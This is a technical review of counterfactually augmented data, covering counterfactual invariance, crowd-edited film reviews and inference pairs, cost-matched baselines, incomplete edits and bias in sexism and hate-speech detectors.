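How much a model still gains from using a spurious cue depends on what developers do with the original pictures. The table uses the dataset with two cues, where both background and time of day match the animal in 95% of pictures, and assumes that every edit works perfectly.

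| Training set | Pictures | Background matches | Time of day matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 8,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Every background replaced at random | 8,000 | about 50% | 95% |
| Originals plus one copy each with a random background | 16,000 | about 72.5% | 95% |
| Originals plus one copy each with the opposite background | 16,000 | 50% | 95% |
| Originals plus one label-flipped copy each | 16,000 | 50% | 50% |

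Random replacement gives each animal an even chance of grass or sand, so about 4,000 of the 8,000 new backgrounds match. If the originals stay, their 7,600 matches bring the total to about 11,600 out of 16,000, or 72.5%. Adding more copies reduces the correlation slowly. With *k* randomized copies of each picture, the share of matching backgrounds is 50% plus 45%/(*k* + 1), which is still 54.5% with nine copies.

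Label-flipping edits reach exactly 50% with one copy per original because each copy has the same background and time of day as its original but the opposite label. This removes the label's correlation with both features. Copies that keep the label and switch to the opposite background remove only the background correlation.

A correlation of 72.5% may be weak enough to change the model's decisions. In the version of the dataset with blurred animals, where shape alone identifies the animal correctly 90% of the time, a cow-like shape on sand was about twice as likely to be a camel as a cow. With one randomized copy per original, it is more than three times as likely to be a cow (0.90 × 0.275 against 0.10 × 0.725). But the background still affects how confident the model should be. A cow-like shape is a cow with probability 96% on grass and 77% on sand. If images with random backgrounds replace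 all the originals, the probability is 90% on both.

### Counterfactual invariance

These edits are meant to produce a model whose prediction stays the same when only the nuisance feature changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls this property counterfactual invariance. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′ of the nuisance feature, where *X*(*z*) is the input as it would have been with that feature set to *z*.

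Checking this directly requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the nuisance feature. Without such pairs, developers can test for a statistical consequence, a form of independence between the predictions and the nuisance feature. Veitch and colleagues show that the right form depends on whether the label causes the input or the reverse.

In the cow pictures, the label causes the input, since the kind of animal determines what the camera records. A perfect shape classifier answers "cow" for 95% of the pictures with grass and 5% of those with sand, because those are the actual shares of cows. A test requiring equal rates on both backgrounds would therefore reject it. The correct test compares pictures with the same label, for example by checking whether the classifier answers "cow" equally often for cows on grass and cows on sand. Movie reviews are similar if the task is to predict the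 writer's star rating, because the writer's opinion shapes the text.

The direction is reversed when a model predicts whether readers will vote a review helpful, since readers vote after reading the text. The nuisance feature is whether the review is positive or negative about the product. Suppose half of the reviews have good content and, independently, half are positive. Readers vote for every review with good content. They also vote for positive reviews with poor content, because products that attract praise also attract generous voters.

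A model that judges content alone predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it passes the test of equal overall rates. It fails the test of equal rates within each label because, among the reviews that readers voted helpful, all the negative ones have good content but only half of the positive ones do. The within-label test suits the cow pictures, but for this task it would reject a model that ignores the nuisance feature completely.

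The right test also depends on the reason for the association. If positive reviews and helpful votes are associated because of how someone selected reviews for the dataset, and not because of a common cause, the test within labels can be the right one even though the text causes the label. The choice of test affects training because some methods penalize a model for failing one of the tests. Veitch and colleagues found that a penalty based on the wrong test did harm.

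*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that a model can pass the right independence test without being invariant. In an image version of one of their examples, a model answers "cow" for grass in daylight and for sand at dusk, and "camel" otherwise. If daylight and dusk are equally common on both backgrounds, the model's answers are independent of the background, but changing only the background of any picture flips the answer. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often such flips can occur for a model with two possible answers.

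They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a prediction is invariant only if it uses nothing that the nuisance feature affects. If the nuisance feature affects every variable, the only invariant prediction is a constant. This could be a serious problem for text, where a writer's style may influence every word. However, "almost all" refers to models without special structure, and the analysis of medical notes by Feder, Wald and colleagues assumes such structure. In their model, some function of the note recovers its medical content exactly, whoever wrote it.

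### When the editor guesses the context

Counterfactual pairs avoid the weakness of the statistical tests if the edits are correct. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) describes how a sensible editor can still produce data that do not make a model invariant. Its example also concerns helpful reviews, and the nuisance feature is the reviewer's opinion of the product. Half of the reviewers like the product, and 90% are sincere. The other 10% are sarcastic, which changes how their opinion affects the tone.

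| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere (90%) | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic (10%) | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

An editor receives a positive review with good content and must write what the reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion. Nine in ten positive reviews come from sincere reviewers who like the product, so the editor assumes this one does too and writes a negative version. Training on the pair teaches the model to treat positive and negative tones alike. But if the reviewer was sarcastic and disliked the product, the opposite opinion would have produced a neutral tone. The editor never writes that version, so the edited pairs don't stop the model from treating neutral reviews differently.

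Mouli and colleagues use the term "context-guessing machine" for any person or program that edits based on the single most likely context. They prove that the resulting data never impose a stronger requirement than counterfactual invariance, and sometimes impose a weaker one. The editor's guesses can therefore leave out necessary comparisons, but they don't add wrong ones.

The review example is easy to fix if the training data include neutral reviews. Only sarcastic reviewers who like the product write neutral reviews, so the editor would guess correctly and produce a positive version, which supplies the missing comparison. The failure therefore depends on the training data containing no neutral reviews, even though they make up 5% of all reviews in the example.

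A numerical example in the paper's appendix rules out this repair. The nuisance variable *Z* is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden variable *U* is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the model receives only *X* = *Z* + 2*U*. An input of 1 can arise from *Z* = −1 and *U* = 1, or from *Z* = 1 and *U* = 0. The first combination is twice as likely, so the editor uses it, changes *Z* to 1 and gets 3. Similarly, the editor pairs −1 with −3. No edit connects 1 with −1, even though the editor has seen every possible input. The model can therefore give one answer for 1 and 3 and another for −1 and −3, in which case its prediction depends on *Z* in the 20% of cases where *U* is 0.

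The example proves the point but doesn't show that guessing the context is worse in practice. A fully invariant model would have to make the same prediction for all four inputs, which would make it useless. A developer might well prefer a model that is invariant 80% of the time.

Mouli and colleagues propose that, instead of guessing the context, editors sample one in proportion to its probability or write a version for every likely context. In the review example, about one in ten edits of positive reviews would then assume sarcasm and produce a neutral version. This requires someone to know that sarcastic reviewers exist, how common they are and how they write.

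Another response is to give the editor information about the context. Feder, Wald and colleagues do this for medical notes by supplying other data from the patient's record. A program imitating a caregiver who always reports blood pressure is then less likely to invent a reading. Similarly, a reviewer's earlier posts might reveal sarcasm. The method assumes that the extra data capture everything that links the choice of caregiver to what the notes would contain.

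Replacing a feature completely can avoid the problem, since one can paste a cow onto a new background without knowing why the old background was there. This works when the nuisance feature can be removed from the input, which is much harder for a reviewer's opinion in a review than for grass in a photograph.

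## Counterfactual examples written by people

Reversing the verdict of a film review requires someone who understands the review, whereas a program can paste a cow onto sand mechanically. Kaushik and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers made label-flipping edits to film reviews and to sentence pairs from SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset.

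For the reviews, the work had four steps:

1. The researchers set aside the longest fifth of the reviews and drew 2,500 at random from the rest, half of them positive and half negative.
2. Two workers revised each review so that the opposite label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily.
3. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, because the verdict was still the same or the text was spam.
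4. For each of the 2,440 reviews with an approved revision, they kept one revision at random. The training set received 1,707 of these pairs.

Workers revised each sentence pair to fit each of the other two labels, once by changing the premise and once by changing the hypothesis, which produced four revisions per original. Three other workers checked every new label, and the researchers settled any disagreements. After discarding about 9% of the data, they had 1,666 original training pairs and 6,664 revised ones.

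In one film review, a worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8, but left the words "sports movie" unchanged. In one sentence pair, the premise described an elderly woman pushing a wheelchair in a crowd, and the hypothesis was "There is an elderly woman in a crowd." A worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, which changed the label from entailment to neutral.

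The instruction to change nothing else still left the workers a lot of freedom. When two workers revised the same review, both changed only about a quarter of the positions that at least one of them changed. This overlap was 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest.

The researchers paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, for a total of $10,778, or about $0.94 for each revision in the final datasets.

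### Accuracy on original and revised texts

The table shows the accuracy of two models on test reviews. The Bi-LSTM is a small recurrent network that processes text in both directions and is trained from scratch. BERT is a larger network that had already been trained on a great deal of text.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
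| 1,707 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,414) | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

The paper's introduction gives 81.7%, but its results table gives 81.5%. The Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on revised ones, and even training on 19,000 originals raised its accuracy only to 68.0%. BERT's accuracy fell much less on the revised reviews.

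A linear model gives some idea of what the edits changed. Trained on the original reviews, it gave "horror" a large negative weight and "romantic" a large positive one, although both words describe genre, not quality. The workers had no reason to edit these words, so when the original and edited reviews are combined, the words no longer predict the verdict.

Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews and trained models on the remaining text, which would fit either a positive or a negative label. The Bi-LSTM still classified 60.2% of intact test reviews correctly, so the remaining text carried some information about the label. BERT classified 49.2% correctly, which is no better than guessing.

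On sentence pairs, BERT was much less resilient.

| Training pairs | Original | Revised hypothesis | Revised premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,666 original | 72.2% | 59.5% | 39.7% |
| 8,330 original and revised | 73.5% | 69.6% | 64.6% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 66.1% | 44.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 74.3% | 54.3% |

A model given only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing, which gives about 35% accuracy. A Bi-LSTM trained on hypotheses alone reached 69.0% with 500,000 original pairs, 60.2% with 8,300 original pairs and 44.0% with 8,300 pairs that included both originals and revisions. The last two training sets are the same size, so the edits caused the drop from 60.2% to 44.0%. The design makes this drop expected, because each original hypothesis now appears once with each label. But 44.0% is still above guessing, so the edits weakened the shortcut without removing it.

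The high scores on revised texts are weaker evidence than they look, because a model can do well on revised test reviews partly by learning how the workers edit. A model trained on both originals and revisions has seen 1,707 revised reviews, written by the same pool of workers under the same instructions as the test revisions, while a model trained only on originals has seen none. When workers made a negative review positive, for example, they often inserted "great", "best" or "amazing". BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. The Bi-LSTM trained only on revisions probably relied partly on these editing habits, since it scored 89.1% on revised reviews and 62.5% on originals.

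Data from a new source don't reflect these editing habits, so they better test whether a model recognizes sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of model on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. With about 3,400 training reviews each, models trained on CAD were more accurate than models trained on the original reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The Bi-LSTM's accuracy rose by 8 to 17 points, and BERT's rose by about 4 or 5.

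### Noise in core and nuisance features

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain these gains with a small linear model:

*x*<sub>1</sub> = *bz* + *u*<sub>1</sub>

*x*<sub>2</sub> = *cz* + *u*<sub>2</sub>

*y* = *ax*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>y</sub>

Here *z* is a hidden common cause, *x*<sub>1</sub> is the core feature, *x*<sub>2</sub> is the nuisance feature and *y* is the label, treated as a number. The *u* terms are independent noise. With unlimited data, linear regression gives *x*<sub>1</sub> a weight of *a* and *x*<sub>2</sub> a weight of zero, even though *x*<sub>2</sub> is correlated with the label.

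This changes if the regression receives only a noisy measurement of *x*<sub>1</sub>. The nuisance feature then helps to estimate the true *x*<sub>1</sub>, so it gets some weight. If *a*, *b*, *c* and all the original variances are 1, the formulas give these weights:

| Noise variance added to core feature | Noise variance added to nuisance feature | Weight on core feature | Weight on nuisance feature |
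|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

If someone instead sets *x*<sub>1</sub> independently of *z*, the nuisance feature is unrelated to the label and gets no weight, however noisy the measurement of *x*<sub>1</sub>. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a label-flipping edit resembles this intervention. The words of a review are not noisy measurements, but the researchers suggest that a network's imperfect representation of those words has an effect similar to measurement noise. They call the analysis speculative and admit a gap between this model and real text.

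Under the model, if the words that workers edited are core features, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a classifier rely more on nuisance features and do worse on new sources. Replacing the unedited words should reduce accuracy on new sources less, or even increase it. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the researchers replaced either all the edited words or all the unedited words. The SVM is a linear classifier that uses word frequencies.

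| Model | Words replaced in training | Film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Edited | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | Unedited | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | Unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

Replacing the unedited words in a review with noise reduced accuracy on Yelp far less than replacing the edited words, even though most words are unedited. This is good evidence that the workers found the words whose meaning carries over to new sources. Words chosen automatically for their influence on a classifier did not show the same pattern. For BERT, however, replacing the unedited words still lowered accuracy on Yelp, so the prediction held only in relative terms.

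A similar test on sentence pairs is harder to interpret. The researchers used only pairs in which annotators had marked at least ten words as relevant, and in many of these the marked words outnumbered the others. Noise in the marked words did more damage than noise in the other words, but it also replaced more of the text.

These tests measure which words the workers chose, not how useful the revisions are as training data. To measure usefulness, the researchers again compared CAD with an equal number of originals, and CAD did better on all three outside sources. It also did better than reviews rewritten by programs.

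### Which baseline is fair?

Suppose a team has 1,000 labeled reviews and pays workers to revise each of them once. Comparing the resulting 2,000 examples with the 1,000 originals shows whether the edits add anything. Comparing them with 2,000 ordinary reviews shows whether an edited review is more useful for training than an ordinary one. To decide how to spend its budget, the team needs to compare them with as many ordinary reviews as it could have obtained for the same money.

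Much of the disagreement about CAD comes from the choice of baseline. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on the CAD set of 8,300 sentence pairs. As baselines, they trained it on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs and on the 1,700 original pairs alone. They tested on MNLI, a second inference dataset with text from ten sources. CAD gave better accuracy than the originals alone but was no better than the same number of ordinary pairs.

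One likely reason is that CAD has less variety, since five versions of one scene contain less new language than five different scenes. The CAD set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size and 21,500 in the originals. The film reviews lost less variety because each original had only one revision, which may partly explain why CAD did better there. Another possible cause is that the edits covered only some of the core features.

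MNLI may be a poor test of whether a model has stopped using a shortcut, because its creators collected it in much the same way as SNLI. In a sample of 8,500 pairs, 407 of the 461 uses of "no" in hypotheses were in contradictions, so a model that stopped relying on negation would gain little there. Huang and colleagues also used a test designed to expose this shortcut, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis without affecting the correct label. Models trained on CAD did worse on it than models trained on ordinary pairs, or even on just the 1,700 originals.

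Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. The edits give this some support, since "no" was among the words workers most often inserted when revising a hypothesis to turn entailment into contradiction.

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, made cost part of the experiment. They asked workers to flip the answers to yes/no questions about a passage by adding or removing at most four words. Each original question and its edits formed a cluster. If a new question costs one unit and an edit costs *r* units, the budget *b* for *C* clusters of *c* questions is:

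*b* = (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) × *C*

A budget of 1,500 units would buy 1,500 new questions, or the following numbers in clusters of four:

| Cost of an edit relative to a new question | Clusters | Total questions |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 750 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | about 535 | about 2,140 |
| 1 | 375 | 1,500 |

When edits cost as much as new questions, the clusters were about as useful as the same number of separate questions. When an edit cost 0.6 times as much as a new question, models trained on clusters were 9% more robust to small changes in a question and generalized 4.5% better to another dataset. Much of the advantage therefore comes from getting more examples for the same money. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and assumed that a new one would cost about $0.60, a ratio of one third.

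For natural language inference, editing an existing example does not appear to be faster than writing a new one. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020), annotators produced three hypotheses for each premise, either by writing them from scratch or by editing pre-filled text. Both methods took 3 to 4 minutes per premise. The comparison is indirect because the annotators edited a copy of the premise or a similar sentence rather than a labeled example. Still, if editing takes as long as writing, it doesn't let annotators produce more examples in the same time.

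Bowman and colleagues also found that weaker shortcuts in the data do not necessarily lead to better transfer. Editing copies of the premise reduced the accuracy of a hypothesis-only model from 57.9% to 40.4%. But when RoBERTa trained on this data before learning eight other language tasks, it scored an average of 69.6, compared with 72.2 when it first trained on data written from scratch. They conclude that such shortcuts are a tolerable side effect of letting annotators write freely.

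For film reviews, CAD would probably do less well in a comparison at equal cost than in one at equal size. Reviews with star ratings already exist in large numbers, so thousands of additional labeled reviews may cost less than 1,707 revisions. Kaushik and colleagues had 19,000 originals available but used 3,400 in their comparison on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. The published gains show that a revised review can be more useful than another original, but not that it is worth paying 94 cents for.

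The models in these comparisons also date from 2020 or earlier. Pretrained BERT gained less from the film-review edits than the Bi-LSTM did, so a current language model may gain even less.

### Edits for testing

The same kind of edit is useful for evaluation, where its cost matters less because testing needs fewer examples than training does. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that dataset creators edit some test examples in small ways that usually change the correct answer. A contrast set is the group of edited examples around one original. A model is consistent on that set if it gets the original and every edited version right.

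"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" introduced contrast sets for ten datasets. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited examples, and it classified every example correctly in 77.8% of the sets. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so the edited reviews were not simply harder. On a test of numerical reasoning about paragraphs, a model's score fell from 79.9 on the original examples to 54.2 on the edited ones.

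Most edits took 1 to 3 minutes, so 1,000 examples required 17 to 50 hours of expert work. The researchers advise against using crowd workers for the edits, since they know less about what the dataset should test. They also keep similar contrast sets out of the training data, because a model might learn new shortcuts from them. CAD-trained models have an advantage on revised reviews because they were trained on similar examples.

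A contrast set can show that a model fails near a particular example, but a perfect score doesn't prove that the model has learned the right rule, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Using the pairs in the loss

Ordinary training on CAD treats an original and its revision as two separate examples, which ignores the information that one is an edited copy of the other. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) uses this information by adding a second term to the loss. The term compares two directions. One is the vector *v* from an example to its counterfactual, which shows what the editor changed. The other is the gradient *g* of the model's output with respect to its input, which shows the change that would raise the output fastest. The added loss is the cosine distance between them:

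*L* = 1 − (*g* · *v*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*v*‖)

For example, suppose a picture has only two features, shape (1 for a cow, 0 for a camel) and background (1 for grass, 0 for sand). An editor changes a camel on grass, (0, 1), into a cow on grass, (1, 1), so *v* is (1, 0). A linear model that gives both features a weight of 1 scores the camel 1 and the cow 2. With a threshold of 1.5, it classifies both correctly even though it uses the background. But its gradient is (1, 1), so the added loss is about 0.29. That loss falls to zero only if the background has no weight and shape has a positive weight.

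This makes the training signal more specific but also makes accurate edits more important. If the editor had changed the grass to sand along with the animal, the loss would have pushed the model to use both features.

*PairCFR* (2024) trains models on pairs of original and counterfactual examples using contrastive learning, which teaches a model to represent some examples as similar and others as different. Its human-edited training data are the film reviews and sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues collected.

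## What happens when edits cover only some of the relevant features

Label-flipping edits stop the features they leave unchanged from predicting the label. This weakens shortcuts, but it also weakens any core features left unchanged. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. This premise entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns the entailment into a contradiction.

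Only the verb differs between the two versions. The words "two", "near" and "lady" appear once with each label, so a model that considers each word separately gives them no weight. But the editor could also have produced a contradiction by changing "two" to "three". The model would miss this because it has learned to ignore numbers, whereas a model trained on ordinary examples might have learned to use them.

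### How much of the core signal must editors change?

Joshi and He analyze the problem with a linear model. The label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each feature *x* equals *ym* plus independent noise with variance 1, where *m* measures how strongly the feature predicts the label. The values of *m*² add up to 1 over the core features and also over the nuisance features, so both sets predict the label equally well in the training data.

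An edit moves a core feature from around *ym* to around −*ym*, the average for the opposite label. After augmentation, the unedited features average zero for both labels. With unlimited data, least-squares regression gives them no weight and gives each edited feature a weight of *m*/(1 + *S*), where *S* is the sum of *m*² over the edited features. The edited features account for a share *a* of the squared core signal.

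| Training data | *S* | Weight on edited core features | Weight on unedited core features | Weight on nuisance features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 2 | none edited | *m*/3 | *m*/3 |
| CAD, all core features edited | 1 | *m*/2 | none left | 0 |
| CAD, share *a* edited | *a* | *m*/(1 + *a*) | 0 | 0 |

Complete edits produce the ideal model, which uses every core feature and no nuisance feature. Joshi and He define a model's error as the average squared difference between its output and the ideal model's output, on test data where the nuisance features are unrelated to the label.

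Let *c* be the sum of *mx* over the core features and *n* the sum over the nuisance features. For the model trained on originals, the two outputs differ by *c*/2 − *c*/3 − *n*/3, or *c*/6 − *n*/3. On the test data *c*² averages 2, *n*² averages 1 and *cn* averages zero, so the error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6.

For incomplete edits, split *c* into *e*, the part from edited features, and *u*, the part from unedited ones. The outputs now differ by (*e* + *u*)/2 − *e*/(1 + *a*). The averages needed are *a* + *a*² for *e*², (1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)² for *u*² and *a*(1 − *a*) for *eu*. Together they give:

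error = (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*))

This is greater than 1/6 when *a* is below 1/2. The paper gives a different formula, 1/2 + *a*/(1 + *a*) − *a*, and a threshold of about 0.767. The results differ because the paper's appendix sets the average product of edited and unedited core features to zero. The two sets are independent for a given label, but both vary with the label, so their average product is not zero.

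The table compares the two formulas. Its last column gives accuracy on the same test data, measured as the share of examples where the model's output has the correct sign.

| Training data | Error | Error by the published formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| CAD, *a* = 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 69.1% |
| CAD, *a* = 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 78.1% |
| CAD, *a* = 0.8 | 0.056 | 0.144 | 81.4% |
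| CAD, all core features edited | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |

Both formulas imply that CAD hurts at *a* = 0.25 and helps at *a* = 0.8. They disagree for *a* between 0.5 and 0.767, where accuracy supports the lower threshold. Either formula supports the paper's qualitative conclusion that sufficiently incomplete edits can be worse than none.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this problem myopia. They use a different linear classifier and measure the angle between its weights and the ideal ones. With the signal strengths assumed here, their formulas also give a threshold of one half. More generally, CAD improves on ordinary data when the ratio of unedited to edited core signal is smaller than the ratio of nuisance to core signal. If the squared nuisance signal were a quarter of the core signal, editors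 would have to cover more than 80% of the core signal for CAD to do better.

The answer also depends on the test data. Suppose the nuisance features predict the wrong label in the test data as strongly as they predicted the right one in training. In the original example, the model trained on ordinary data would then do no better than guessing, while the model with *a* = 0.25 would still be right 69.1% of the time. Even very incomplete edits can therefore be worthwhile if the main concern is that a shortcut will reverse.

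### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

Nobody can measure *a* for real sentences, so Joshi and He used edit types as a rough substitute for core features. They sorted the edited sentence pairs from Kaushik and colleagues into six types. Lexical edits replace a few words with others of the same part of speech, and phrase replacements change short phrases. The other four types change number words, add or remove a negation, only insert words, or only delete them.

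They then trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single kind, and trained a baseline on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on test sets made from each kind of edit.

| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Number | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Lexical edits | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
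| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions gave the best result on insertions, but on lexical edits it scored more than 7 points below training on ordinary data. Training on phrase replacements transferred better, probably because that category is broad and includes many of the changes found in the other categories.

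The baseline in this table was trained on a single random sample of ordinary pairs, apparently a lucky one. Over five samples, the baseline's accuracy averaged 71.4% on insertions and 69.1% on number words. Models trained on lexical edits, also averaged over several samples, did better than this averaged baseline on all six kinds of edit. Models trained on insertions still did worse on four, including lexical edits (71.1% against 75.1%). The largest gap was on negation (57.8% against 66.8%), but that test set contains only 80 examples. The experiments show fairly clearly that CAD helps most on the kind of edit it contains, but only training on insertions consistently lowered accuracy on other kinds.

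On yes/no questions about a passage, training on CAD alone did no better than guessing, so Joshi and He added 683 edits of one kind to a training set of 9,427 examples. Adding negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9%, but lowered accuracy on lexical edits and phrase replacements by about 2 points. Adding lexical edits raised accuracy on every kind tested, from under 2 points on negation to nearly 12 on phrase replacements and lexical edits.

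Adding ordinary examples reduces the problem. In the linear model, if edited copies make up a share *q* of the training set, features that editors never change keep 1 − 2*q* of their original association with the label. The association disappears at one edit per original, where *q* is 50%, but four-fifths of it remains when *q* is 10%. When Joshi and He used 7,000 sentence pairs, of which 10% were edits, training on insertions no longer hurt performance on lexical edits (80.4%, against 79.9% for ordinary pairs). But the gain on insertions also shrank to less than a point. Ordinary examples restore the label's association with nuisance features as well as with unedited core features, which removes much of the protection that CAD was meant to provide.

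### More kinds of edit, more data, better models

If incomplete coverage is the problem, a training set with more kinds of edit should generalize better even if it is no larger. Joshi and He tested this on MNLI, the outside dataset that Huang and colleagues had used. They kept the training set at 1,400 examples and started with only insertions, then added one kind of edit at a time, and accuracy rose as the variety increased. However, insertions had transferred least well of the three kinds they tested separately, so part of the rise may have come from replacing insertions with better edits.

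Collecting more edits did not have the same effect. In training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, CAD gave better accuracy on MNLI than ordinary pairs, but in larger sets ordinary pairs did better. On the yes/no questions, adding more CAD lowered the score on a different dataset. This is probably because each new ordinary example can contain a core feature the model hasn't seen, while workers keep making the same few kinds of change.

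CAD also lost its advantage with a better pretrained model. BERT reached 60.2% on MNLI with CAD and 59.7% with the same number of ordinary pairs, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa reached 70.0% with CAD and 73.8% with ordinary pairs. Joshi and He suggest that RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, can already learn from the rare but varied core features in ordinary data.

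Fan and colleagues, in contrast, found that RoBERTa's average accuracy on MNLI was 67.9% with the originals alone and 71.0% with CAD, and that CAD generally did better than an equal amount of ordinary data. Both groups report 70 or 71% for RoBERTa trained on CAD, so they disagree mostly about how well it does with ordinary data. Joshi and He's result agrees with the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that CAD had no advantage for RoBERTa.

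Incomplete edits are probably less of a problem for film reviews. Fan and colleagues argue that sentiment depends on relatively few core features, so an editor is likely to change most of them, whereas a contradiction between two sentences can come from a verb, a number, a place or many other details.

Even in reviews, though, editors mostly change words and leave the sentence structure alone. Fan and colleagues cite a positive review containing "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa trained on originals classified it as positive with a probability of 0.99, while the version trained on CAD narrowly classified it as negative. The second prediction seems to reflect the word "predictable" but not how "but" changes the sentence's meaning. Five hand-picked cases can't show how common such errors are, but incomplete edits should produce errors of this kind.

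### How editing habits strengthen a shortcut

Incomplete edits make some core features look like nuisance features. Nuisance features can also look like core features when an editor changes them along with the meaning. If workers usually turn an entailment into a contradiction by inserting "not", the word appears on only one side of those pairs. Pairing then fails to balance the word across the two labels, and training on the pairs further encourages the model to treat negation as a sign of contradiction.

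Huang and colleagues had suspected that the edited sentence pairs strengthened the correlation between negation words and the contradiction label, and Joshi and He confirmed it. Contradiction was already the most common label among the original hypotheses with a negation word, and adding the edits increased its share. Joshi and He compared RoBERTa trained on CAD with RoBERTa trained on equally many ordinary pairs, using two tests in which negation is misleading. On the artificial stress test that Huang and colleagues also used, accuracy was 49.6% with CAD and 57.5% with ordinary pairs. On natural MNLI examples in which the hypothesis contains a negation word but does not contradict the premise, accuracy was 55.7% with CAD and 63.3% with ordinary pairs, so the effect was not limited to artificial sentences.

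CAD also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. Among examples where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, entailment was more common in CAD than in the original data. Editing habits could explain this too, since reusing the premise's words or deleting a detail is an easy way to write an entailed hypothesis. But Joshi and He could not show that the stronger correlation made models worse. On a test set designed to expose reliance on overlap, both models scored below 10% on the non-entailment examples, which left little room for a difference.

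### Sexism and hate speech

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, examined how people edited sexist and hateful social media posts to reverse their labels. For sexism, 79% of the edits changed a gender word. One worker turned "Females should not commentate on sport" into a harmless post by replacing "Females" with "AI". Edits to the hate speech data were more varied, with about 55% changing an emotional word and 23% changing a word for a social group, such as "immigrants".

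Sen and colleagues trained BERT on each of three sets of edits. One contained only edits to gender or group words, another only other kinds of edit, and the third equal numbers of both. On posts from a different source, edits to gender words worked best for detecting sexism, while the mixture worked best for detecting hate speech. Sen and colleagues call these results mixed. The results don't contradict the linear model, in which one kind of edit is enough if it covers most of the core signal, but they don't support a simple rule that more variety is better.

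Overall scores also don't reveal one kind of error. In the sport example, "should not commentate" appears with both labels, and only the gender word differs. A model could therefore learn to label a post sexist because it mentions women. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, using both hostile and harmless posts that contain gender or group words.

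| Detector (BERT) | Training data | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Originals | 16% | 64% |
| Sexism | Originals and CAD | 37% | 33% |
| Hate speech | Originals | 36% | 44% |
| Hate speech | Originals and CAD | 43% | 24% |

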